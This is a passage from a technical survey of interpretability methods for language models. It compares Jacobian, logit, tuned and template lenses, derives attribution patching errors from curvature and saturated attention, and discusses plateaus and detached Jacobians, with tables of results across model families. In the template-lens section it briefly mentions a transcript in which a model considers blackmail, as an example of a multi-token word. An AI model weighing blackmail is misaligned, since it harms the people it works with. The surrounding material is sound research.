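The layers in between show that two lenses can have similar vectors and still give different readings. From about layer 38 to layer 58, the cosine between Jacobian-lens and logit-lens vectors rises from near zero to around 0.7 (1 means the same direction, 0 means right angles), but the two lenses rarely have the same top word. Their readings converge only between layers 62 and 92, while the tuned lens continues to give the eventual output.

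In the early layers, tuned-lens and logit-lens vectors have a cosine of about 0.9, but the two lenses almost never produce the same word. Gurnee and colleagues traced the difference to the tuned lens's constant vector b. Without b, the two lenses give nearly identical readings. Since b is the same for every input, the tuned lens's advantage at these depths comes from information about which words are common, not from the particular activation. Training may contribute to this. Belrose and colleagues initialize A as the identity matrix and train for only 250 steps, so A may stay near the identity where a better map is hard to find. The comparison at these depths is therefore weak evidence about how the best possible regression would relate to the average Jacobian.

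Jacobian-lens and logit-lens vectors converge later in a smaller model. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) compared the two for 203 words in Gemma-3-4B-it, which has 34 layers. Their average cosine similarity was 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20, 0.51 at layer 27 and 0.79 at layer 33.

### A lens built on Stein's lemma

The template lens provides a more direct test of Stein's lemma. Gurnee and colleagues developed it because the Jacobian lens has only one vector per token, and many words consist of several tokens. In a transcript where a model considers blackmail, for instance, the Jacobian lens's top readings include the fragment "black" but not the whole word.

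To build a template for a word w, the researchers had Claude write short passages that end just before w would naturally appear. They ran the model on these passages and averaged the activations at the last position to get a mean μ_w. With μ for the mean over the other words and S for the covariance matrix of the activations, the template is

t_w = (S + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ),

where λI is a small multiple of the identity matrix that keeps the inverse stable. No derivatives appear in the formula, so this is a correlational analysis.

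The link to the Jacobian lens goes through the probability g(x) that the next word is w when the activation is x. Let p be the average of g(x). Then

Cov(x, g(x)) = E[g(x)(x − μ)] = p(μ_w − μ),

because weighting the activations by g(x) gives the activations that precede w. Multiplying by S⁻¹ turns the left side into the slope of a regression of g(x) on x. By Stein's lemma, this slope is the average gradient of the probability of w. The template therefore points along the average gradient if the lemma applies and λ is small.

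The two lenses perform about equally well on concepts that are single tokens. About half of a set of 126 multi-fact prompts and 112 swaps used such concepts. On these, the template lens was slightly worse than the Jacobian lens at reading concepts and modestly better at swapping them. On an older set of 50 concepts, the template lens was better at reading and worse at swapping. The Jacobian lens did much worse on words longer than one token, while the template lens did not. Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the template for Beethoven changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from "Russian" to "German".

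So a correlational method can produce directions that work as interventions. But in some cases the template lens, like the tuned lens, shows the answer in early layers where the Jacobian lens shows intermediate concepts. It also does poorly in the final layer, where its top ten words included the word the model was about to produce only 67% of the time in one set of transcripts.

### Which assumption fails?

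Both of the lemma's conditions fail here because the activations are not Gaussian and the output depends on more than one activation. Either failure could make a regression read out the model's final answer instead of its intermediate steps.

The first factor is the shape of the distribution. Suppose one coordinate m of a middle-layer activation represents Mars and is 0 on 99% of inputs and 10 on the rest. The later layers add m to the score for "Mars" and max(0, 3m − 15) to the score for "red", so they compute the colour only if Mars is clearly present.

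| | "Mars" | "red" |
|---|---|---|
| Average derivative with respect to m | 1 | 0.03 |
| Regression slope on m | 1 | 1.5 |
| Change in score after patching m from 0 to 10 | +10 | +15 |

The average derivative ranks "Mars" first, but the regression ranks "red" first, and patching agrees with the regression. On most inputs, a tiny increase in m does not trigger the step from Mars to red, so that step contributes little to the average derivative. A derivative-based lens therefore underestimates the effect of Mars on the answer, but for the same reason it is better at showing that the activation contains Mars. This would explain why the Jacobian lens is best at finding intermediate concepts but worst at predicting the output.

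The second failure can occur when attention in a later layer copies the answer from another position in the prompt. If an earlier layer's activation at the current position correlates with that answer, a regression attributes the answer to the activation, even though the answer has not yet reached that position. The Jacobian avoids this omitted-variable error because it holds the earlier layer's activations at the other positions fixed.

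Both errors should disappear near the end of the network. Little computation remains, so the map to the output is nearly linear, and a linear map requires no assumption about the distribution of activations. There are also few layers left in which other positions can contribute. We would therefore expect the near-perfect agreement seen in the last few layers whichever error dominates earlier. Yan and colleagues estimated the errors from nonlinearity and from non-Gaussian activations in Qwen3-8B, an open model, and found that both shrink towards the output. Guo and colleagues separated the two sources of error for linear probes and found that both were large.

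The lenses also differ in a way unrelated to Stein's lemma. The tuned lens learns to predict the next token, while the Jacobian lens also counts effects on all later ones. Gurnee and colleagues tried restricting the Jacobian lens to the current position and report fairly consistent results across such choices. Still, the restricted version beats the logit lens only slightly, so a good part of the Jacobian lens's advantage seems to come from the later positions. A cleaner test of the lemma would fit a regression to those positions too.

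### Effects that cancel

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, reject the explanation based on Stein's lemma because transformer activations are heavy-tailed, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. This is a good objection to treating the Jacobian lens as a regression, although Yan and colleagues give an exact formula for the error that non-Gaussian activations cause.

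Ostrow and colleagues also argue that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians it averages. In four open models, the average Jacobian's 100 largest singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches the directions it amplifies most, differed from those of the individual Jacobians.

To describe what survives the averaging, they factor the effect of a unit direction v exactly. Let K be the Jacobian for one context and one distance between positions. Then

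|J v| = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v),

where

- a(v) is the average length of Kv, which measures how large the effect of v is.
- ρ_τ(v) is the fraction of that length left after averaging over later positions within each context.
- ρ_c(v) is the fraction of the remainder left after averaging over contexts.

Both fractions lie between 0 and 1. If a direction raises a word's score in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, ρ_c is zero, and the lens misses the direction however strong its effect is.

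Tests of the formula used small transformers trained to predict sequences with known hidden states. In one experiment, a key in the preceding token determined whether a hidden state appeared as itself or as its opposite. If both happen equally often, the two cases cancel, and an ideal predictor's average Jacobian for that state is zero even though the predictor fully uses it. The cancellation was less complete in the trained transformers, but the lens still ranked the hidden states in the order that the theory predicts.

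Something similar may happen to ordinary words with many meanings. In Gemma-3-4B-it, Zahedi and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens ranks a country first or second among all words at the country's own token, from layer 1 onwards. The words in their antonym and translation tasks ranked only about 200th at layer 4. Words with more senses in the dictionary they used, where "flat" has 24 and "decorative" has one, tended to rank lower. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that averaging keeps only what a word does consistently across contexts, and that the model has to determine which sense applies before the lens can detect the word.

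### Better readings from altered derivatives

Several modifications of the Jacobian lens improve it by moving it away from the true average derivative. The post *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* introduced one of them, the R-lens, which averages in the same way but changes the backward pass. It treats the divisor in each normalisation step and the factor by which an activation function scales its input as constants. Where the network multiplies two quantities, it gives each half the credit. These rules remove some of the terms through which errors build up over many layers.

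On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens gives "Japan" at the token "sushi" from layer 2, and the Jacobian lens only from layer 14. The R-lens recovered more concepts than the Jacobian lens on all the larger models, but had no advantage on the smallest ones. On nearly all models, ablating the R-lens vectors for intermediate concepts reduced accuracy on 30 multi-fact questions much more than ablating the Jacobian-lens vectors did.

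*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) notes that the R-lens leaves the model's forward computation unchanged, so it reads the same activations as the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens's noisy readings in early layers are therefore partly due to raw gradients, and don't prove that those layers contain nothing worth reading.

Gurnee and colleagues found a related effect: ablations could have a larger effect when they blocked the gradients that describe how an activation changes attention patterns. Yan and colleagues instead changed which position pairs went into the average. A small share of pairs accounts for most of the squared size of the Jacobians, and they built lenses for Qwen3-8B from only the pairs with the largest Jacobians. Keeping the top 20% of pairs raised the average number of places per prompt where an intermediate concept appeared among the top ten words from 18.7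 to 22.1 across six tasks. Keeping only the top 1% lowered it to 16.5.

These changes help, which suggests that the average derivative is only approximately the right quantity. It seems to work because it roughly captures how later layers use an activation, but a few very large or unstable derivatives can obscure this.

The unmodified Jacobian lens does badly on GPT-2. On GPT-2 small, it gives the model's own next token a worse rank than the logit lens does at all 11 layers compared. The Jacobian lens is also the worst predictor of the next token on Claude, but on GPT-2 it is worse even at predicting the five tokens that follow, which should be its strength. Too little data is probably not the cause, because fitting the lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 doesn't help, and on Sonnet 4.5 as few as 10 were enough for it to beat the other lenses. GPT-2 is a hard comparison, since the logit lens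 works unusually well there. On GPT-2 medium, adding a multiple of the identity matrix to J_ℓ, which amounts to blending the two lenses, brings next-token agreement at layer 12 slightly above that of the logit lens. These tests did not check whether the Jacobian lens can find unspoken concepts in GPT-2.

Comparisons of Jacobians across layers or models also have to include the learned factors in the final normalisation step. In Gemma-4-31B, this step multiplies each coordinate by its own factor, and some factors are about 30 times smaller than others. As a result, the directions that move the final residual stream most are not the ones that move the word scores most, and steering along those residual-stream directions has little effect.

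### Swapping and pushing

Zahedi and colleagues show most clearly, in experiments on Gemma-3-4B-it, that the better vector depends on the intervention. They gave the model five examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, followed by a question, and then edited the residual stream at a single token and layer.

Each swap replaced the question's country with another at the country's token. At the best layer, swaps along Jacobian-lens vectors produced the new country's capital in 73% of cases. In a similar task with products and the companies that make them, these swaps succeeded in 45% of cases. At the same layers, swaps along logit-lens vectors succeeded in 2% and 16% of cases, and random edits of the same size in at most 1%. Patching in the whole activation from a prompt about the new country or product succeeded in 99% and 95% of cases.

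Swaps with either lens almost always failed for antonyms and translations, although patching succeeded in 80% to 88% of cases. The activations contained the information, but not along the average gradient. Swaps least resembled the successful patch for the words that the lens ranked poorly.

Even a clear reading does not guarantee that the model uses the concept at that position. Some prompts named a city and asked for the capital of its state or country. The lens could read that state or country both at the city's token and at the end of the prompt. Swapping it at the city's token could redirect the answer 92% to 98% of the time, but the model did not use it at the end of the prompt. The Jacobian lens applies the same matrix at every position, so it cannot show whether the model uses a concept at a given position.

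The researchers also pushed the model towards a particular answer by adding the vector for that answer, scaled to the length of the activation, at the last token. Logit-lens vectors worked best in layers 7 to 9, where they made the chosen word the top prediction every time, while Jacobian-lens vectors did so in at most 7% of cases. The Jacobian lens caught up only between layers 22 and 30.

This is the opposite of what the average derivative predicts. Of all directions of a given length, J_ℓᵀu should raise the word's score most, on average and before normalisation. But that prediction applies to a very small step, and the push was as large as the activation. It also averages over contexts and later positions, whereas the test covered only the next token in one kind of prompt. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that the logit-lens vector succeeds because the residual stream carries it to the output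 almost unchanged. The Jacobian-lens vector depends on later layers to turn it into the word, which they mostly fail to do at the last token.

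## When does a gradient predict the effect of an intervention?

Most interventions are far larger than the infinitesimal step that a gradient describes. The gradient can still predict their effect if it stays nearly constant between the old activation and the new one.

### A first-order estimate

Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching in 2023. It needs only two forward passes, which record the activations on the two inputs, and one backward pass. Patching every component of the largest models exactly can take millions to billions of forward passes (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*).

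To derive the estimate, imagine making the patch gradually. Let φ(t) = M(a + tδ), so that the activation moves in a straight line from a at t = 0 to a + δ at t = 1. The effect of the patch is φ(1) − φ(0), and the slope along the way is φ′(t) = ∇M(a + tδ)·δ. If the slope kept its initial value throughout, the effect would be exactly φ′(0) = ∇M(a)·δ, which is the attribution patching estimate. Taylor's theorem gives the error:

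φ(1) − φ(0) − φ′(0) = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) φ″(t) dt.

Here φ″(t) = δᵀH(a + tδ)δ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M. If the curvature of M in the direction of the patch never exceeds C, then |φ″(t)| ≤ C|δ|². Since 1 − t integrates to ½,

|error| ≤ ½ C |δ|².

Doubling the length of a patch doubles the estimate but quadruples this bound, so the gradient is most reliable when the patch is small and the function is nearly linear.

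The gradient can predict the effect badly when the function is curved, as with tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. Suppose M = tanh(a) and a is 3, where the curve is almost flat. Setting a to 0 changes M by −0.995, but the slope at 3 is only about 0.01, so the gradient predicts −0.03. Moving a from 0 to 3 changes M by 0.995, but the slope at 0 is 1, so the gradient predicts 3, even though M can't rise by more than 1 from there. The two patches change M by equal and opposite amounts, but the second prediction is about 100 times as large in magnitude as the first.

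When gradients are used to shortlist components for exact patching, underestimates do more harm than overestimates. Exact patching will correct an overestimate, but a component left off the shortlist because its effect was underestimated is never patched.

### Saturated attention and cancelling paths

Kramár and colleagues found two situations in which attribution patching misses components that matter. The first is saturation in attention. An attention head scores each earlier position by taking the dot product of a query vector from the current position and a key vector from the earlier one. A softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If a position has weight α, the derivative of α with respect to its own score is α(1 − α), which is close to zero when α is near 0 or 1. For example, if there are two positions and the first scores 7 higher than the second, the first has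 a weight of 0.999. A patch that makes the first score 7 lower than the second reduces this weight by 0.998, but the gradient predicts a reduction of 0.013.

One remedy is to recompute the softmax exactly whenever a patch changes queries or keys, and to use the gradient only for the computation after the softmax.

The second situation is cancellation. A component can affect the output along several paths, and the gradient adds up their contributions. Suppose a head raises M by 5 directly and lowers it by an estimated 4.9 through a later layer, so its estimated total effect is 0.1. If the later layer saturates and the true indirect effect is −4, the head's true total effect is 1, ten times the estimate, even though the estimate for the indirect path was off by less than a quarter. Kramár and colleagues block some of the paths during the backward pass, so that the opposing contributions no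 longer cancel and the method can detect the head.

In their comparison, attribution patching outperformed all the other approximations they tried, and adding both remedies improved it further. To check for components the improved version still misses, they proposed patching random groups of the components it ranked low and seeing whether the output changes.

Saturated attention may matter more for some interventions than for others. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compared patching the whole state with swapping only a part of it, which was learned by training to change the model's answer. Freezing the attention weights preserved 0.90 of the effect of a whole-state patch, so little of that effect depended on attention shifting to other positions. For the learned swaps, much of the effect outside the intended route came through changes in the attention weights. A small attention weight α becomes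 large only once its score rises by about log(1/α), or 6.9 for α = 0.001. A learned direction can produce such a rise where a whole-state patch does not, and a gradient taken at the starting point would not predict it.

A softmax can also make a gradient and an intervention both understate how much an attention head depends on some information. If two positions carry the same information and one loses attention, the other gains it, and the head's output hardly changes. The derivative and the effect of intervening on one position are therefore both small. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a form of self-repair inside attention, similar to the way backup components take over when researchers ablate a head.

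### Averaging the gradient along the path

There is an exact version of the gradient estimate. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

φ(1) − φ(0) = ∫₀¹ φ′(t) dt = δ · ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + tδ) dt.

If we replace the gradient at the starting point with the average gradient along the path, the error disappears. For tanh, the average slope between 0 and 3 is 0.332. Multiplying it by the change in input gives 0.995 when moving from 0 to 3 and −0.995 when moving from 3 to 0.

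*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, a way of dividing a network's output among its inputs. The method assigns input i the share (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x. The shares add up to F(x) − F(x′), which is called completeness. The formula is the same as the Aumann–Shapley rule of 1974, which economists use to divide a joint cost. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives completeness from the fundamental theorem for line integrals and notes that the gradient must exist along the path, which ReLU and max functions do not guarantee.

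Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. Let F = x₁x₂, with the baseline at (0, 0) and the input at (1, 1). The straight path attributes ½ to each input. A path that raises x₁ first and then x₂ attributes the full 1 to x₂, because F stays at zero while x₁ rises. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no attribution method is free of such choices, and that researchers should report the baseline and path along with the result.

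Neither division of credit predicts the effect of patching. Starting from (0, 0), setting x₁ alone to 1 leaves F at zero, and so does setting x₂ alone. To predict the effect of patching one component, we must change only that component and let the change propagate through the rest of the network. The patch then determines both ends of the path, and the path's shape doesn't matter because we only want the total change in output. Integrated gradients computed over all components at once takes less compute, but it divides credit for their joint effect instead of predicting the effect of patching each one.

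A rougher method is to take a single gradient halfway along the path. For tanh this gives ±0.542, which is poor but better than the starting gradient in either direction. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, estimates from midpoint gradients came close to the true effect of whole-state patching at the readout. On mirrored sets of patches, the starting gradient's error was, to leading order, about twice as large as the midpoint gradient's and opposite in sign. Averaging the starting-gradient estimates for a patch and its reverse gives the trapezoid rule, and in textbook calculus that rule's error is −2 times the midpoint rule's.

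### The curvature of the whole network

A different way to improve the estimate is to keep the next term of the Taylor series. Zhang and Wang write the effect of a patch as

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M(a)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder,

where the remainder is at most L₃|δ|³/6 and L₃ limits how fast the Hessian changes along the path. The Hessian itself would be enormous for a large activation, but the formula needs only the vector Hδ. A second backward pass supplies it by differentiating the number ∇M(a)·δ.

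The second term also gives a warning sign. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score,

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M(a)·δ|),

which is the size of the second-order term relative to the estimate. A score near 0 suggests that the estimate is sound. At 1, the correction would either double the estimate or cancel it.

It might seem enough to look at the curvature of the patched unit alone. Suppose a neuron computes f(z) and the rest of the network turns its output into M = G(f(z)). By the chain rule,

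M″ = G′·f″ + G″·(f′)².

The first term comes from the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the second from curvature anywhere downstream. Across three model families, Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network, M″, was 2 to 66 times the local curvature f″, and that the two had a correlation of only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with f″ produced errors above 750%, much worse than no correction. But the comparison, as they describe it, leaves out the factor G′, which converts a change in the neuron's output into a change in M. That omission may explain part of the gap, and correcting with G′·f″ would be a fairer test of the local approach.

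Adding the second-order term in a single step does not fix either tanh estimate. The term works much better if we split the patch into n steps and recompute both derivatives at each one, which shrinks the bound on the remainder by a factor of n².

| Estimate for tanh | From 3 to 0 | From 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | −0.995 | 0.995 |
| Gradient at the start | −0.030 | 3.000 |
| Gradient at the midpoint | −0.542 | 0.542 |
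| Second-order, one step | −0.118 | 3.000 |
| Second-order, five steps | −0.977 | 1.016 |

When the input to tanh changes from 3 to 0, the reliability score is about 3, which clearly indicates that the gradient estimate is unreliable. When the input changes from 0 to 3, the estimate is three times too large, but the score is exactly zero because tanh has no curvature at 0. The score uses the curvature only at the starting point, so it doesn't reflect curvature further along.

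In practice, the score is a useful but crude filter. On 3,600 attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, its rank correlation with the true relative error was 0.48. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components, including 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. The score did far better when Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest patches. Among the rest, a bad estimate had a higher score than a good one more than 97% of the time in every model they checked.

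### Five model families

Zhang and Wang tested the corrections on GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. In the names task, the model must continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and the patch comes from a prompt with the names swapped. In the years task, it must complete a date range with a later year. In the facts task, it must predict the next word of a factual statement, and the patch comes from the same prompt with one word replaced at random. The errors below are averages over the five components with the largest true effects, given as percentages of the range of true effects.

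| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, years | 7.4 | 0.6 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
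| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |

The theory works well on the names task in GPT-2, Qwen and Llama. The error comes mostly from curvature, and five steps remove most of it. In Pythia, the patch is so large that one second-order step overshoots and doubles the error, but five steps bring it back down.

The last three rows are harder to explain. The error of integrated gradients should approach zero as researchers add steps, but in Pythia it was 17.3% with ten steps and 18.8% with about 40. On factual prompts, the methods that use several points along the path barely improve on the single-step correction. Either the gradient changes so abruptly that evenly spaced points miss the change, or the gradient calculation and the patch differ in some way unrelated to curvature.

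Better estimates do not always change the conclusions. On the names task in GPT-2, attribution patching already found 19 of the 20 most important heads, and the second-order correction found all 20. The correction helps most with individual heads near the cutoff. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated words ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The head's reliability score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

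### Measuring a few patches exactly

The corrections take more compute than patching itself. Integrated gradients needs a separate backward pass for each head at each step, because each head must be changed while the others stay fixed. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten steps require 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this takes about 25 GPU-days for one task. Patching all 1,024 heads takes only 1,024 forward passes, and a forward pass takes less compute than a backward one. Even the one-step correction needs an extra backward pass for each head, so it is hard to see when a researcher would prefer it to an actual patch. Flagging unreliable estimates doesn't avoid these extra passes, because the reliability score requires the same second-order term as the correction.

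It seems better to use the computation for exact patches and learn from the errors they reveal, as *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) does. In an example on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error of attribution patching. Most of the errors on a single prompt had the same sign, and a component with an error on one prompt tended to have a similar error on others.

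The first version of the method works on a single prompt. It patches a small sample of components exactly, takes the median error, and adds this to the estimates for all the components it did not patch. It uses its remaining exact patches on the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using all the exact patches on the components with the largest estimates.

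The second version learns a separate correction for each component from a set of earlier prompts. On factual completion, it reduced the error in the components' estimated average effects by 75% to 79% without any exact patches on the new prompts. It must be used on up to a few thousand prompts before it saves more computation than the initial measurements required.

Averaging attribution patching over many prompts removes random errors but not errors with a consistent sign, so even a very large data set can give a precise but biased estimate. The tanh example suggests one way such a bias could arise. If the model is confident on the original prompt, the output is near the flat part of a curve, where gradients understate the damage that a patch can do.

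### Two robots and a missing normalisation step

Agreement also varies between models that perform the same task. Attribution patching failed to predict even the ranking of patching effects in the robot-control model π0.5. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* applied the same tests to a second model, GR00T N1.7, and found that attribution patching predicted patching effects very well, with a Pearson correlation of 0.946 and a Spearman correlation of 0.972.

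The gradient's worst errors in π0.5 came from instructions in which the researchers had reversed a direction, such as "left" to "right". In four layers, the gradient predicted a near-zero or slightly positive effect, but restoring the original activation produced a strongly negative one. Leaving out these instructions raised the Spearman correlation only to 0.251, so they only partly explain the weak correlation. The researchers suggest that those layers have a threshold or saturation effect.

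Some of the curvature in such an experiment can come from the metric M, which here was the squared distance between the model's predicted movement and the correct one. Even in a perfectly linear network, a patch that changes the prediction by a vector d changes the squared distance by |d|² more than the gradient predicts. This extra term is always positive, but in the four layers the true effect was far below the estimate, so the network's own nonlinearity must have caused those errors. The two models differ in too many ways to determine why GR00T N1.7 is so much closer to linear.

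In language models, the normalisation steps seemed a likely source of error in gradient-based predictions. Each step divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, so doubling an activation leaves the normalised result unchanged, and the derivative in that direction is zero. If a patch reversed the activation from a to −a, the gradient of this step would predict no change, but the normalised result would change sign.

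Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested this suspicion by removing normalisation from GPT-2 models. They replaced the divisors with constants, one step at a time, and retrained the models briefly after each replacement. The resulting models predicted text almost as well as the originals. They then compared attribution patching with activation patching on 480 prompts from the names task, using GPT-2 Small. Attribution patching was no more accurate in the model without normalisation than in one that kept it and had the same amount of retraining. The average improvement was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers.

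Removing normalisation did fix a simpler estimate, direct logit attribution, which calculates how much a component's output adds to a word's score by treating the final normalisation's divisor as a constant. Its average error was 49% in the original model and zero in the model without normalisation, because no other nonlinearity lies on the direct path from a component to the word scores. The effect of a patch in the residual stream also passes through attention and MLP layers (the blocks of neurons between attention layers), which evidently cause error even without normalisation.

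### The size of a gradient is a different measure

Some results that seem to count against attribution patching are about a different quantity. In *The Gradient-Causal Gap*, Ye (2026) trained ten small transformers to reverse lists of numbers and ten to sort them. For each network's 20 components, Ye compared the size of the gradient, rather than the attribution patching estimate, with the loss of accuracy after ablation. The rank correlation averaged 0.73 for reversal and 0.32 for sorting, and was −0.11 in one sorting network. Ye concludes that gradient-based measures of importance become unreliable as tasks get harder, and extends the criticism to integrated gradients.

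Ye's measure is the length of the gradient of the training loss with respect to a component's weights, whereas attribution patching multiplies the gradient with respect to an activation by the change in that activation. Even in a linear network, these can rank components in opposite orders. Let M = 10a₁ + a₂, and suppose a patch increases a₁ by 0.01 and a₂ by 5. The derivative of M is 10 with respect to a₁ and only 1 with respect to a₂, but the change in a₁ increases M by 0.1 and the change in a₂ increases it by 5. Multiplying each derivative by the change in its activation gives both effects exactly.

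A weight gradient also means something different from an activation gradient. Training adjusts the weights until the average gradient of the loss is close to zero, even for components the network relies on completely. A small weight gradient may therefore mean only that training has little left to change in a component.

Ye's results are therefore a reason not to use gradient size to decide which parts of a network to remove. In the sorting network with the negative correlation, ablating two components with small gradients cut accuracy on longer lists from 65% to 33%, while ablating two with large gradients raised it slightly, to 68.5%. These figures come from one network, and in a reversal network, ablating either kind of component caused a large loss of accuracy. These experiments don't test whether the gradient multiplied by the change an ablation makes predicts the ablation's effect.

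### Activation plateaus

A whole network can be flat around an activation, as tanh is flat around 3. In 2024, Stefan Heimersheim, then at Apollo Research, took residual-stream activations from an early layer of GPT-2 Small and rotated them in random directions. The model's output stayed on a plateau, barely changing until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, and then changed quickly. When Heimersheim started instead from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the output began to change immediately.

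Heimersheim proposed error correction as the explanation. If a network represents more features than it has dimensions, the features interfere with one another, and later layers need some way to filter out the resulting noise. A small random change would spread over many features and affect each too little to matter. Heimersheim also warned that GPT-2 might simply behave strangely on activations unlike those from real text. Later work on the choice of baseline made a second finding look weaker, namely that the output responds sooner to changes towards another real activation than to random changes.

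Several layers that each flatten the response slightly can together produce a plateau, because the chain rule multiplies their slopes. If each of ten layers has a slope of 0.5 near an activation, the combined slope is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. If each has a slope of 1.5 at some point between two activations, the combined slope there is about 58. In GPT-2 Large, moving gradually from one input's activation to another's often produces a flat stretch, a sudden change and a second flat stretch, and the pattern is sharper when the change passes through more layers. Freezing the MLP layers' outputs removes the plateaus, while freezing the attention layers' outputs makes little difference. The plateaus also persist in a version of the model without normalisation, which is consistent with Baroni and colleagues' findings on attribution patching.

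On a plateau, the gradient correctly predicts the effect of a small change but badly understates the effect of a large one. Similarly, weak steering may do almost nothing, while somewhat stronger steering may change the answer.

Plateaus are also difficult for integrated gradients. Suppose M rises from 0 to 1 along the path according to ½ + ½tanh(100(t − ½)), so that the true effect is 1 and about three-quarters of the rise occurs within 2% of the path. The gradient at either end is practically zero. With ten evenly spaced points, the average gradient is 5 if one point falls exactly on the middle of the jump, but 0.002 if the two nearest points fall equally far to either side. Such jumps could explain the errors that remained in Pythia and Gemma after ten or more steps, but testing this would require tracing the gradient along those paths.

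### An exact matrix that is not the derivative

A network's output on a given input can be written exactly as a matrix times that input, but the matrix need not show how the output would respond to a change. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) does this with a "detached Jacobian", which is computed by running the model normally but altering the backward pass. Like the R-lens, the method holds the normalisation divisors and the nonlinear factors in the activation functions at their values on the current input. It also freezes the attention weights, so the remaining computation is linear. Multiplying the resulting matrices by the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens, reproduces the model's output embedding to a relative error of about one in a million, whereas the ordinary Jacobian does not reproduce the output. Golden demonstrated the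 method on several model families, including a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters.

The activation function Swish shows why. It multiplies its input by a gate, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so f(x) = x·σ(x). At x = 2, the gate is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. If we freeze the gate, the slope is 0.881, and multiplying it by 2 gives the output. The true derivative, which also includes the change in the gate, is 1.091, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.182 instead of 1.762.

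| Swish at x = 2 | True value | Frozen gate | True derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope times input, compared with the output | 1.762 | 1.762 | 2.182 |
| Change when x rises to 2.1 | 0.109 | 0.088 | 0.109 |
| Change when x falls to 0 | −1.762 | −1.762 | −2.182 |

The true derivative predicts the effect of a small change in x, while the frozen slope, f(x)/x, predicts the effect of ablating x to zero. Because f(0) = 0, the frozen slope is the average slope between 0 and x, which is also what integrated gradients would give with a baseline of zero. This may help to explain why ablating the directions found by the R-lens did more damage than ablating those found by the Jacobian lens.

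The match with ablation does not hold in a network with many interacting parts. The activation function in Llama multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and Golden freezes one of them. The detached Jacobian therefore omits any effect the input has through the frozen quantity, however strongly the output depends on that quantity. The Jacobian also omits any effect that works by redirecting attention.

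It is also easy to construct a matrix that reproduces one output. For any nonzero input vector x and output vector y, the matrix yxᵀ/|x|² maps x exactly to y, regardless of how the network computes y. Golden's matrices, however, are derived from the network's computation, and their most strongly amplified directions correspond to recognisable words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", these include "bridge" among the inputs and "most", the predicted next word, among the outputs. The matrices describe how the inputs contribute to the output when the gates and attention weights are held fixed. Golden notes that they reconstruct the output only at the input where they were computed, not even at nearby inputs.

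## What does a network's behaviour on data leave open about its derivatives?

A matrix can reproduce a network's output at one input without being the network's derivative there. Similarly, two functions can agree on every input in a data set and still have different gradients at each of those inputs.

Suppose that the data always have x₂ = x₁, and consider the functions

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + c(x₂ − x₁).

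The bracket is zero on every input in the data, so the output is x₁ for every c. The gradient is (1 − c, c). With c = 0 it is (1, 0), as in the copied-unit network, and with c = 1,000 it is (−999, 1,000).

The data determine only the sum of the two slopes. When both coordinates rise by 1, the output rises by (1 − c) + c = 1. If x₂ rose by 1 while x₁ stayed the same, the output would rise by c, but the data contain no such case.

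A backward pass or a patch of x₂ gives the value of c in any particular network. The two methods agree perfectly, but c describes how the network responds to inputs absent from its training and test data.

Input coordinates are rarely exact copies of each other. If x₂ is x₁ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, then c = 10 gives the gradient (−9, 10) but changes the outputs by only about 0.1. The less the data vary in some direction, the less we can infer from the outputs about the slope in that direction. A good fit to the data does not require c to be small, though training may keep it small for other reasons.

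### Slopes along the data and across it

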